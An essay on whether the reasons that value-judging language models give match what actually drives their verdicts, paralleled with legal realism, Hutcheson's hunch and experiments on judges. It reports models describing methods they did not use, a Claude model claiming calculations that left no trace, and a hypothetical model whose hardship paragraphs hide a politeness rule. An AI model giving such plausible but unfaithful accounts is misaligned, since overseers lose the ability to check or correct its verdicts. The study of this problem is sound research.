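# Verdicts and stated reasons in models trained to justify value judgments

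## How a model learns to give verdicts and reasons

A language model that judges a moral or legal question usually produces a verdict, such as "acted wrongly" or "response A is better", and a justification, which states reasons for the verdict. Developers can train the two together or on separate data. If the data are separate, nothing in the training ties the stated reasons to whatever produced the verdict. Lawyers have long had a similar worry about judges. The American legal realists of the 1920s held that judges write opinions to support decisions they have already reached, and one federal judge, Joseph Hutcheson, said that he decided by hunch. With a model, the problem matters for the overseer, the person or system that must accept, reward or correct the verdict, because the overseer often has little besides the justification to go on.

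Suppose two models judge the same 100 disputes between landlords and tenants who paid their rent late. Each file contains the payment record and a letter from each side, and the model decides whether the landlord may evict the tenant. Model A compares the hardship to the tenant of losing the home with the hardship to the landlord of waiting for the money, and finds for the side that would suffer more. Model B finds for the side that wrote the politer letter. In 90 of the disputes, the side that would suffer more also wrote the politer letter, so the models agree on those and differ on the other ten. Both models attach a competent paragraph about hardship to every verdict.

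An operative reason is a feature of the case that actually influenced the verdict, so changing that feature could change the verdict. The operative reason is hardship in Model A and politeness in Model B, although the models' stated reasons are similar.

### Why a verdict came out, and why it is right

Philosophers distinguish reasons that favour an action from reasons for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor (Britain's finance minister) who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The good reason still exists, but she doesn't act on it. The entry also recognises reasons that explain an action without favouring it or motivating anybody,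 and a model's operative reasons fit best in this third category. Calling politeness operative in Model B is a claim about cause and effect and doesn't imply that the model has motives.

Stated reasons are faithful when they match the operative reasons. They are plausible when a reader finds them convincing, whether or not they are faithful or true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two properties and should measure them separately. A justification is sound when its premises are true and support the verdict, regardless of who wrote it or what caused the verdict. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use a stricter definition, which requires the conclusion to follow logically from the premises. Moral and legal arguments seldom meet that standard, so support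 is the fairer test for them.

A model can give a sound explanation that is unfaithful to how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed the internal computation of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked for its method, the model described the school procedure of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which also gives 95 but was not the method it had used. The technical write-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of models, offers a cause that applies well beyond arithmetic. A model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, and it learns to add by a different process.

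Anthropic reports that Claude has also claimed to calculate the cosine of a large number when the tracing methods found no evidence of any calculation. Such a claim can be neither faithful nor sound and still look plausible to someone who cannot check it. Conversely, if Model B wrote "the tenant's letter was more polite", the reason would be faithful, but hardly anyone would find it convincing or think it a sound ground for deciding who keeps a home. Model A might find for a landlord because she owns one flat, has no savings and would lose her own house first. If the figures are right, that reason is faithful and sound, but a reader who assumes that landlords are rich may not believe it.

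Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes its explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that asking people to rate the explanation does not show whether it is faithful, because such ratings measure plausibility. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests instead, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

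### Examples, rewards and teachers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. After training the model on a very large body of text, developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer they want. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the sample answer more probable given the tokens before it. In the eviction disputes, the sample answer could be the single word "tenant" or a paragraph by a housing lawyer. Fine-tuning on the lawyer's paragraphs teaches the model how a lawyer's justification reads. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any text generator trained on human explanations learns mainly to produce plausible ones, and that nothing guarantees they faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

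Training by reward works on whole answers. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model. A second model then writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the second model more likely to produce the tokens of the higher-scoring answers. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum, developers can drop the reward model and reward correct answers directly. A reward model only approximates what people want, and Lambert warns that training can over-optimise against it.

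Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a slower process, the teacher. The student may simply copy the teacher's text, which amounts to fine-tuning on examples that a machine wrote. It may also match the teacher's probabilities, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain. At each position the training then minimises

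$$-\sum_a q(a)\,\log \pi(a),$$

where $q(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi(a)$ is the student's. Probabilities carry more than the bare word does: a teacher that puts 0.7 on "tenant" and 0.3 on "landlord" also conveys that the case is close. In the on-policy variety the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies guidance along the way. None of this transfers the teacher's route to its answer unless that route is in the outputs. If the teacher deliberates for a page and the student copies only the last word, the student acquires the verdict and must find some way of its own to reach it. Even a close copy of a teacher's style can leave a gap in competence, Song and Zheng note.

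### Three arrangements

$P(v \mid x)$ is the probability of a verdict $v$ given the case $x$, and $P(r \mid x, v)$ is the probability of a set of reasons $r$ given the case and the verdict.

A model can write its reasons first, producing the reasons $r$ from $x$ and then the verdict $v$ from $x$ and $r$. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) call this reason-then-decide in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* A model can also give its verdict first, producing $v$ from $x$ and then $r$ from $x$ and $v$, which is called decide-then-reason.

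A separate writer also works from $x$ and $v$, but it is another model or a separately trained part of the same one. Training it does not change the judge, and it has no access to the judge's internal computation. When Models A and B return the same verdict on the same dispute, the writer receives the same inputs for both and has no basis for giving different reasons. The same paragraph about hardship would then be faithful for Model A but unfaithful for Model B.

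One practical reason to have a model decide first is that verdict labels are easier to collect than explanations, which somebody has to write. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, compared verdict-first and reasons-first systems on a task in which the model says whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With explanations for only a tenth of the training examples, the reasons-first system labelled 83.87% of test cases correctly and the verdict-first system 90.81%, because the verdict-first system could still train its predictor on every label. With all the explanations available, the reasons-first system rose to 89.22%, still below the verdict-first system's 90.81%. The models were small, and the accuracy result does not hold for every task, since written reasoning now helps a good deal in logic and mathematics. But explanations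 still take more work to collect than labels.

It is tempting to suppose that reasons on the page before the verdict must have led to it. Probability theory gives no support for that. Any joint distribution over verdicts and reasons factors both ways:

$$P(v, r \mid x) = P(v \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, v) = P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r).$$

Suppose a machine judging an eviction dispute can cite either hardship or the terms of the lease as its reason. A verdict-first machine finds for the tenant with probability 0.60, then cites hardship with probability 0.90 if the tenant won and 0.45 if the landlord won. It therefore produces "tenant, hardship" with probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, and cites hardship overall with probability 0.54 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.72. A reasons-first machine that picks hardship with probability 0.72, then finds for the tenant with probability 0.75, also produces "tenant, hardship"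 with probability 0.54. The other three combinations can be matched in the same way. Someone who ignores the order of the text could not then tell the two machines apart, even from a million outputs.

Intervening on the stated reason can tell the two machines apart. If we force both to cite the lease, the reasons-first machine finds for the tenant with probability 0.06/0.28, or about 0.21, while the verdict-first machine stays at 0.60.

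Real language models are less clear-cut than either machine. A model that writes its verdict first may have processed the hardship in the file before writing anything, so its later reasons can still be faithful. Likewise, the verdict may already be present in the internal state of a model that writes its reasons first. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, observe that a system that must explain an answer before giving it will first need to predict that answer implicitly. In *e-SNLI* (2018), which introduced human-written explanations for the sentence task above, a network that saw only the explanation predicted the label with 96.83% accuracy, which suggests that the verdict can vary very little once such an explanation is complete.

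Cox and colleagues tested whether the verdicts of five small models could be predicted before the models wrote out their reasoning. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, at the last token before the reasoning began. They scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. When the task was to judge whether some social behaviour was acceptable, the probe predicted the eventual verdict with an AUC of 0.993 to 0.998. For logical deduction, the range was 0.688 to 0.878. Written reasoning also helped little on the social task, where Gemma 2 9B scored 89.8% without it and 88.6% with it. On the logic task, its score rose from 65.4% to 89.6% with written reasoning.

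A predictable verdict is weaker evidence than it seems, because the verdict in an easy case is predictable however the model reaches it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives this general caution in its title. Changing the model's internal state provides stronger evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether models that reason at length before answering would call a software tool. They added a direction associated with calling a tool to the models' activations. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. The model originally explained that it could not play music, but with the added direction it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. The intervention caused both the reasoning and the action, even though the reasoning appeared first.

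How much the written reasons contribute to the answer seems to depend heavily on the task. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped a model after each step of arithmetic word problems and demanded the answer. The model could almost never give it early on, and the answer developed over the steps. The social judgments studied by Cox and colleagues are among the tasks where the reasons contribute least, though that finding comes from short everyday cases and small models. Steering also had little success in changing the answers of the one model they tested that had special training in reasoning.

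### Why value judgments are harder than arithmetic

A teacher with an answer key can mark 95 as correct and ignore the student's explanation about carrying the 1, but the eviction disputes have no agreed key. Samway and colleagues point out that standards for good moral reasoning vary across cultures, ethical frameworks and individuals, so nobody can check it against an objective ground truth, as they can with mathematics or logic. Legal verdicts are somewhat easier to check because a statute or precedent may settle a case, but people tend to litigate the cases that neither settles.

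Developers use majority opinion as a makeshift answer key, but it records what people approved of. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer in a comparison is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer shown may be wrong. When raters read a justification along with the verdict, their approval depends partly on how convincing they find it. An unfaithful explanation of a sum does little harm if the sum is right, but in an eviction dispute an overseer relies much more on the stated reasons, because they are most of the evidence that the verdict is right.

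The verdicts reveal little about how each model decides. An overseer who trusts Model A and checks Model B against it finds 90% agreement and a sensible paragraph about hardship each time. Samway and colleagues warn that models can reach seemingly appropriate decisions through flawed reasoning and then fail to generalise. In a new city where landlords hire lawyers to write their letters, the politer letter nearly always comes from the landlord, so Model B evicts tenants whom Model A would let stay. Its paragraphs about hardship read as well as before.

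## The realist claim that judges decide first and write reasons afterwards

An American judge who decides a disputed case usually publishes an opinion stating the verdict and the reasons for it. A traditional opinion starts from a rule of law, applies it to the facts and derives the verdict. The legal realists doubted that judges reach their verdicts in that order.

The realists attacked formalism, which treats law as a connected system from which a competent judge can work out the right result. Schlegel (2011), in *American Legal Theory and American Legal Education*, describes the version Joseph Beale defended in a treatise on the conflict of laws. Beale held that legal principles, standards and rules "tend to form a single homogeneous philosophical system". But even he admitted that some rules were arbitrary, and few American lawyers ever thought judges work like calculators, so the realists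 were partly attacking an exaggerated version of formalism.

The realists' better argument was about premises. A court had allowed a school board to turn away a teacher who would not promise to stay out of a teachers' union. Jerome Frank, a practising lawyer, pointed out that the court could equally have begun from the principle that public officials may not discriminate unreasonably between applicants. It could then have called the board's condition unreasonable and found for the teacher. Frank stressed in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that both arguments look equally flawless and that formal logic doesn't supply the premises of either.

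Karl Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia, saw a similar freedom in how late nineteenth-century lawyers handled precedents, the earlier decisions that courts are supposed to follow. He wrote in *On Philosophy in American Law* (1934) that when precedents conflicted, lawyers called the ones they liked "sound" and disregarded the others as "unsound".

### Hutcheson's hunch

Joseph Hutcheson had been a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven years when he described his own method in *The Judgment Intuitive* (Hutcheson, 1929). He recalled that as a young lawyer he had a "slot machine mind" and thought a learned judge was making a poor joke when he announced that he would wait for his hunch. Experience later changed Hutcheson's mind. He compared himself, only half in jest, to Rabelais's Judge Bridlegoose, who studies all the papers in a case and then throws dice.

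Hutcheson first reads all the evidence and law on both sides. If the case is plain, he decides it "more or less offhand and by rule of thumb". If it is close, he broods over it and waits for the hunch, a flash of understanding that connects the question to an answer. He then goes through the legal categories and concepts that might help, directly or by analogy, and selects those that support the answer he wants.

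Hutcheson tested at least some of his hunches before he relied on them. In a lawsuit over a collision at sea, each crew swears that the other ship was at fault, and he had found that clever liars often make better witnesses than honest men. So the judge imagines the collision with everyone where their own testimony put them, and looks for the point where a story stops making sense. When he has a hunch, he rearranges the scene to fit it and checks whether the sequence of events now fits together. An opinion that described this process could be quite faithful to how he decided.

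Hutcheson says he is speaking only of the decision, not of the "apologia", the opinion in which the judge explains or excuses the result. A judge needs the apologia because "while the judge may be, he cannot appear to be, arbitrary".

Hutcheson's best example is a patent case in which one side called the device an invention of the highest order and the other called it a mere mechanical advance. Hutcheson announced that he would read everything and then wait. If the device contained a flash of invention, he said, his mind would give back an answering flash. One lawyer smiled and said that, next to dice, the hunch offered the best chance of justice. The other looked impatient. Hutcheson got his hunch, found the patent valid and infringed, and wrote an elaborate opinion in support. The first lawyer was satisfied because the hunch was correct, and the second because the opinion was persuasive.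 Both sides accepted the result, so the opinion was plausible even to the side that lost. But their acceptance is no evidence that its reasons were faithful, and by Hutcheson's own account he wrote it to support his hunch.

Hutcheson also mentions judges who "make the soundest judgments and write the dullest opinions on them". Higher courts upheld their decisions but hardly ever for the reasons they gave. The higher court then acts much like a separate writer, supplying new reasons for a verdict that somebody else reached. If Hutcheson is right about these judges, reaching good verdicts and writing good reasons are separate skills. He gives no count, though, and an affirmed verdict shows only that a second group of judges agreed with the result, perhaps on a hunch of their own.

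A judge may also be unable to say what led to his decision. Hutcheson says that the hunch sometimes stays with the judge while he writes his opinion, but at other times the path to the decision "becomes wholly lost to view" once the case is over.

### Radin, Frank and Llewellyn

In the article, Hutcheson interprets Max Radin, a law professor who published a theory of judicial decision in 1925, as saying that a judge decides by hunching and that "the ratiocination appears only in the opinion", though he phrases this as a question. Radin's view, as Hutcheson reports it, is milder. Radin's judge hears the case, concludes that it ought to go a certain way, and then searches for a legal category that fits it. A result seems desirable to the judge when his training, experience and general outlook make it strike him as the proper legal consequence of the facts. This is more than a feeling, since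 legal rules may have been shaping his outlook for decades.

Frank quoted the gloss as Hutcheson's own statement, omitting the question and any mention of Radin. He thought it described all judges fairly well, because people in general start with a vague conclusion and look for premises to support it. He cited an earlier example, James Kent, a celebrated New York judge of the early nineteenth century. Kent told a correspondent that he mastered the facts, saw where justice lay, and only then searched the authorities. A technical rule sometimes got in his way, but he "almost always found principles" that suited his view.

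*Law and the Modern Mind* also contains some evidence that doesn't depend on judges' memories. A legal scholar named Tulin had compared how different states dealt with drunk drivers who ran somebody over. Georgia's courts held that extreme recklessness could amount to "assault with intent to kill". Iowa's courts required an actual purpose to kill, so the same driver was guilty only of reckless driving there. The courts seemed to disagree about the meaning of intent, but Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was light and Iowa's was heavy, so both interpretations led to roughly the same punishment. Frank concluded that the courts had started from the punishment they thought adequate, which would make the size of the penalty an operative reason, although the stated reasons were about intent.

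Frank put more weight on the judge's personality. He suggested that a witness's accent or cough might stir an old memory in the judge and so affect how much of the testimony the judge believed. He cited a survey of New York magistrates from 1914 to 1916. One magistrate discharged only one of 546 defendants charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 not guilty. The magistrates judged different defendants, but the cases would have to differ enormously to explain that gap.

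Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, argued that the freedom comes from legal method itself. He counted 26 ways of handling precedents in one day's opinions from a good state court, and he considered all of them correct. A court may apply a rule to a new situation, saying that the rule is too well settled to disturb, or refuse to, saying that nobody has ever extended the rule to such a case. Courts have similar room with statutes. Under one accepted maxim, a statute cannot go beyond its text, but under another, a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose.

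Llewellyn did not think that judges could do as they liked. He argued that their choice is usually guided by the "sense of the situation", the court's view of what would be a sensible result in cases of that type. By his estimate, the court sees that result so clearly in about six appeals out of ten that lining up the precedents is nearly automatic. He thought the leeway was legitimate only when a court used it to serve that sense, and that a liberty proper in an extreme case would be an abuse if courts took it every day.

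### Four claims

The realists are often credited with a single thesis, but there are at least four claims here:

- The hunch comes before the reasons.
- The opinion does not report what produced the verdict.
- Legal rules do not determine the result.
- It is proper for judges to decide this way.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a statute requires thirty days' notice before an eviction and the landlord gave ten. An experienced judge sees the answer at once, so the verdict comes before the reasons, but the rule still determines it. Conversely, a judge who finds two lawful readings of a lease may compare them for a month before leaning towards either. The rules leave the result open, but the judge did not start from a hunch.

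A judge may also report a hunch openly. In 1964 Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote "I know it when I see it". Wright (2006), in *The Role of Intuition in Judicial Decisionmaking*, notes that many readers find this startling. In Wright's view, Stewart was only admitting what all judges do. Readers are troubled because he offered so little besides the intuition, and courts usually have to defend their results in public.

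The fact that a judge decided before writing the reasons does not establish whether the opinion is faithful, and the same is true of a model that gives its verdict first. To show that an opinion is unfaithful, one has to show that something other than the stated reasons influenced the verdict, as Tulin's comparison did.

The claim about rules varies most in strength. Modak-Truran (2001), in *A Pragmatic Justification of the Judicial Hunch*, reports that scholars broadly agree that law is indeterminate but agree little on what that means. At one extreme, Anthony D'Amato has argued that even the requirement that a US president be at least 35 is indeterminate. Llewellyn claimed far less, and Frank accepted that rules both suggest hunches and help a judge check them. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, attributes a different idea to Frank, that a rule, however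 clear, does not by itself give a judge a moral reason to follow it. This idea concerns whether rules bind judges, and it could be true even if every rule had only one possible meaning.

Hutcheson also argued that it is proper for judges to rely on hunches. He thought that practical reasoning needs some impulse behind it, and that since a judge may not take either party's side, he must become an advocate for the just solution. Many readers thought he was recommending pure feeling. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) reports that Hutcheson returned to the article in 1961, called its title misleading and denied that a judge may ignore applicable precedents because abstract justice seems to favour the other side.

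### Discovering a decision and justifying it

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom replied to the realists while accepting much of their psychology. He distinguished how a judge discovers a decision from how the judge justifies it, a contrast Hans Reichenbach had drawn for science in the 1930s. An opinion belongs to the justification and isn't meant to describe how the judge reached the decision, so leaving out the hunch is not a flaw.

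The distinction is easy to accept in mathematics. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described how solutions came to him suddenly, for example while out walking, after long and apparently fruitless work. He then worked out the result and verified it. Nobody rejects a proof because the idea came during a walk. The comparison suits Hutcheson particularly well, because Ralli traces his picture of judging back to Poincaré's through two intermediate authors.

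A justification is therefore no less sound because the judge started from a hunch and the opinion omits it. Deciding by hunch can also be proper, provided that a judge who cannot justify the result gives it up. Frank thought that judges ordinarily do. He wrote that anyone who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will look for another, "unless he is arbitrary or mad".

But the reply is much weaker if Llewellyn is right that several correct answers are usually available. Suppose the law settles 80 out of 100 eviction disputes and a sound opinion could go either way in the other 20. Judge Bridlegoose throws his dice in every case, and throws again whenever he cannot write a sound opinion for the result. He will get all 80 settled cases right. In the other 20, who keeps a home depends on the dice, yet all 100 opinions are sound. If he replaces the dice with an unstated preference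 for landlords, landlords win all 20 open cases, and someone reading the opinions one at a time will find no error.

Checking a proof is enough in mathematics because a false conjecture has no valid proof. In law, checking the justification is enough only where the rules determine the result, and the realists dispute that they do. Wasserstrom's distinction can't settle that dispute, but it does show that the claim about rules matters more than the claim about hunches, because how the judge reached a verdict makes little difference when only one verdict can be justified.

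### A theory of what explains decisions

In essays collected as *Naturalizing Jurisprudence* (2007), the philosopher of law Brian Leiter argues that the realists' central claim was about causes: in deciding cases, judges respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. He distinguishes two ways in which law can be indeterminate. The legal reasons may fail to justify one result over another, or they may fail to explain why the judge reached the result.

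An older criticism is that the realists defined law as whatever courts decide. The essay in Jotwell calls this a persistent misreading and cites H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* as an example. Frank invited that reading in 1931, when he praised Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes in *Are Judges Human?* for teaching that law meant specific decisions in concrete cases. Still, Leiter's reading is more useful here because it makes realism a testable hypothesis. If judges respond mainly to the facts, changing a legally irrelevant fact should sometimes change the verdict, and experimenters have since tried this on real judges.

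This reading doesn't require judges to decide by hunch, since a judge who deliberates for a month could also be responding to the facts. It also allows decisions to be predictable. Anyone who knew the penalty for reckless driving could have guessed how Georgia and Iowa would interpret intent. Leiter thinks the realists were strongest when they described shared responses of this kind, as Llewellyn did, and weaker when they focused on the quirks of individual judges, as Frank did. The New York magistrates' decisions suggest that these quirks matter too, at least in minor cases that a magistrate decides quickly and alone.

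John Dickinson, a law professor, had already objected that someone who knows the rule can often make "a fairly safe prediction" without knowing anything about the judge's psychology. Frank quoted the objection and answered, "One fears not." Neither counted cases, and they may have had different ones in mind. A landlord who gave ten days' notice instead of thirty will probably hear from a lawyer that he cannot win, and never go to court. Rules could therefore settle most disputes but explain a much smaller share of the verdicts in the law reports.

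On Leiter's reading, opinions may well omit what moved the judge, and the claim about rules is more true of some kinds of cases than others. This reading explains how judges decide but leaves open whether they should decide that way.

### The hunch as expertise

Hutcheson's defenders can say that a good judge's hunch is a trained skill. Psychologists who studied firefighters and other experienced decision makers found that these people often recognise a familiar pattern and act on it without comparing options. A good judge's hunch would likewise come quickly because of long practice, and it would be much better than rolling dice.

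The argument rests on the assumption that hunches come first. It also explains why judicial opinions may leave them out, since experts often cannot say what they noticed. Ralli quotes a physician who felt that "there's something wrong with this story" even though the patient met all the criteria for major depression. The argument counts against the realists' bolder statements about rules, because a hunch that grew out of years of applying rules would tend to follow them.

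Whether judges should decide by hunch depends on the question before them. *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* (Berger, 2013) argues that intuition helps judges solve problems, such as finding a parallel between two lines of precedent. Berger thinks it misleads them when they judge people or predict the future, for instance when they decide whether a witness is trustworthy or which parent will do better with a child. Many trials depend on questions about people or the future. Hutcheson's collision cases involved both kinds of question, and his distrust of plausible witnesses suggests that he recognized the difference.

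Quick recognition also describes Hutcheson's method poorly, because he used his rule of thumb for familiar cases and kept the hunch for those he still could not resolve after long study. Ralli therefore prefers to think of good intuition as a locator, which shows the judge where to look next but is often wrong about the details. A judge who treats a hunch that way still has to investigate, and the expertise argument does not justify skipping that step.

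Psychologists usually expect intuition to become reliable when the setting is regular and people find out whether they were right. A firefighter soon learns whether a floor they judged safe held. A trial judge learns whether a higher court reversed the decision, but rarely learns whether the witness was lying or whether the child would have been happier with the other parent. Experience may therefore make judges much better at recognizing which verdicts will survive an appeal than at recognizing which are right.

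## What judges' opinions reveal and what writing them prevents

Hutcheson could report that his opinions left out the hunch because he had experienced it himself. Other readers have to guess what moved an opinion's author. An experimenter can learn more by changing a legally irrelevant fact in a case and comparing the written reasons as well as the verdicts.

### The general's appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tried this on 32 US federal judges at a seminar at Harvard. Each judge had just under an hour to decide an appeal before the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The file closely followed a real case. A general had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing it was shelling civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The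 question on appeal was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crime. Both sides agreed that if it does, the general must go free.

The researchers randomly varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges got a Croatian general who had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped run a reconciliation commission. Others got a Serbian general who had told the trial court that his only regret was that "too few of Serbia's enemies died". Neither man's attitude affects what aiding and abetting means. The precedent, from the same tribunal, required specific direction in some files and rejected that requirement in others. Neither version settled the appeal, but law professors surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the general.

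The judges upheld the Serb's conviction in 13 of 15 cases and the Croat's in 7 of 17, a gap of 45 percentage points. The precedent had no detectable effect. Eleven of the 18 judges whose precedent favoured conviction upheld the conviction, as did 9 of the 14 whose precedent favoured acquittal.

Spamann and Kloehn's *Online Appendix* (2026) prints what every judge wrote, usually a single paragraph. The judges discuss the statute, the precedent, how much the general knew, and the danger of criminalizing everyone who supplies an army. No judge gives the general's nationality or attitude as a reason. The closest is a judge who upheld the Croat's conviction and mentioned in passing "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

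The judges treated the precedents in ways Llewellyn would have recognised. Five judges assigned the Serb defendant cited the precedent that favoured conviction, and all five followed it. Six assigned the Croat defendant also cited it, but three did not follow it. Several judges given the precedent against conviction dismissed its key sentence as dicta, remarks that a court did not need for its decision and that later courts may disregard. One judge admitted that the precedent favouring conviction was also dicta, and proposed turning it into law.

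The experiment cannot identify which opinions were unfaithful, because each judge saw only one general. Many of the judges who upheld the Serb's conviction would presumably have upheld the Croat's too, for the reasons they gave. Judges whose opinions were unfaithful weren't necessarily hiding anything, since a judge may not notice that dislike of a defendant has made the prosecution's argument look stronger. The gap also may not be due to remorse alone, because the two files differed in several ways. For instance, the Croat had worked with NATO.

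With only 32 judges, a few odd entries matter a lot. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong verdict, because their reasons support the opposite one. Correcting those gives 14 of 15 against 9 of 17, a gap of 40 points. Three more judges gave no reasons. One of them wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment, but is counted as a vote to acquit. Without those three, the gap is 33 points. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small tables, then gives about an 8% chance of a result at least that extreme if the general's identity made no difference.

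### Larger experiments

The sympathy effect shrank when the researchers extended the study to other countries. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, report on 299 judges from seven countries, including the American judges. The unsympathetic general lost his appeal only nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant (p = 0.06). In a separate preregistered experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy. The original 45-point effect is therefore a poor guide to how much judges' feelings usually matter.

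The result for precedent held up better. Outside the United States, some judges received a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision in the case on which the file was based, which is about as strong as precedent gets. They affirmed only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent supported the opposite outcome. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was eleven points, which could still be chance. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true effect could be fairly large. Even so, judges seem to have cited precedent much more than it influenced them.

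In China the mismatch ran in the opposite direction. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in surveys that precedent played little or no part in their work. When Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave Chinese judges a realistic case, the precedent seemed to influence their decisions. The judges spent longer reading prior cases than statutes, yet rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons. A simple explanation for both results is that judges cite what their legal system expects them to cite, whether or not it influenced them.

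In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) also experimented on serving Chinese judges and found that facts outside the law could sway them. The judges then used a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. An overseer who checks for bias by looking for bad legal arguments may therefore miss it.

All of these judges decided invented or adapted cases, with no real defendant and no higher court to reverse them. The Americans in the seven-country data wrote 94 words on average, and a full opinion might reveal more of what drove the decision, or conceal it better. Generalising from judges to other people is also risky. When Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the general's appeal to 91 law students at elite schools, the law affected the students' decisions but sympathy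 did not.

### When an opinion "won't write"

Judges often describe writing an opinion as a test that a verdict can fail. A judge votes to affirm, starts on the opinion, and finds that "it won't write", meaning that no professionally acceptable opinion leads to that result, so the judge has to change the vote. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) quotes several judges to this effect. One of them, Alvin Rubin of the federal appeals court, thought that most of his colleagues had had the experience.

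Part of the explanation is that a judge writing an opinion goes back to the record and the cases, and may find a forgotten fact or an awkward precedent. The judge also has to spell out steps that are easy to skip in thought. For example, a judge can move from "the landlord gave notice" to "the notice was valid" without noticing the inference, but a written opinion has to support the second statement with a date and a section of the statute. Richard Posner, another federal appeals judge, added that a writer who reads his own draft starts to wonder how an audience would react, and so becomes more critical of it.

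This testimony does not show how often votes change, and a judge who switched while writing might also have switched after rereading the file. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested the effect of writing on Chinese judges by varying whether they gave their verdict or their reasons first. In one case, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit somebody, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay for all of the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Of the 44 judges who gave their verdict first, 14 ordered full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote their reasons first. The judges who wrote first were also less confident that they had decided correctly, which fits the idea that writing had made them question their first reaction.

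Another of Liu's cases came closer to measuring bias. Three men robbed a woman and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond self-defence. Some also learned that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, which another court would deal with. This information raised the average sentence from 0.74 years to 2.04 among judges who decided straight away, but only from 0.62 years to 0.96 among those who wrote reasons first.

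Liu also gave the judges a theft case in which some learned of an earlier conviction, which the law required them to consider. Learning of it added about a year to the sentence, whether or not the judges wrote first. Writing therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the irrelevant fact but not the relevant one. But the groups were small, and the difference between writing first and deciding directly in the bribery case was only marginally significant. Making judges wait one minute before deciding worked about as well as making them write. Much of the benefit may come from slowing down, in which case the "won't write" story overstates the effect of writing.

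### How writing can distort a judgment

Oldfather concludes from the psychological research that writing usually improves a decision or at worst leaves it unchanged, though he warns that the experiments took place in settings very unlike courtrooms. The exception is verbal overshadowing, in which trying to justify a choice in words makes the choice worse. Liu mentions studies in which deliberation led to poorer aesthetic judgments and left people less satisfied with goods they had chosen. Oldfather expects this kind of problem in cases that depend on many facts and on impressions that a judge can hardly put into words. He also suggests that a writer who has committed to one line of analysis may stop seeing others.

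A related danger is that writing favours whatever is easiest to cite. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes four experiments on cases where the legal rule conflicts with the fair result. *Judicial Decision Making*, a Bar-Ilan University summary of research on the same tension, reports that judges who give written justifications lean towards the formal rule and away from equity. Liu's motorcycle case may be an example. He treats full compensation as the more careful decision because the law required it. Someone who thinks the rule too hard on a poor man could reply that his poverty was a good reason for leniency, and that the judges dropped it because they had no statute to cite for it.

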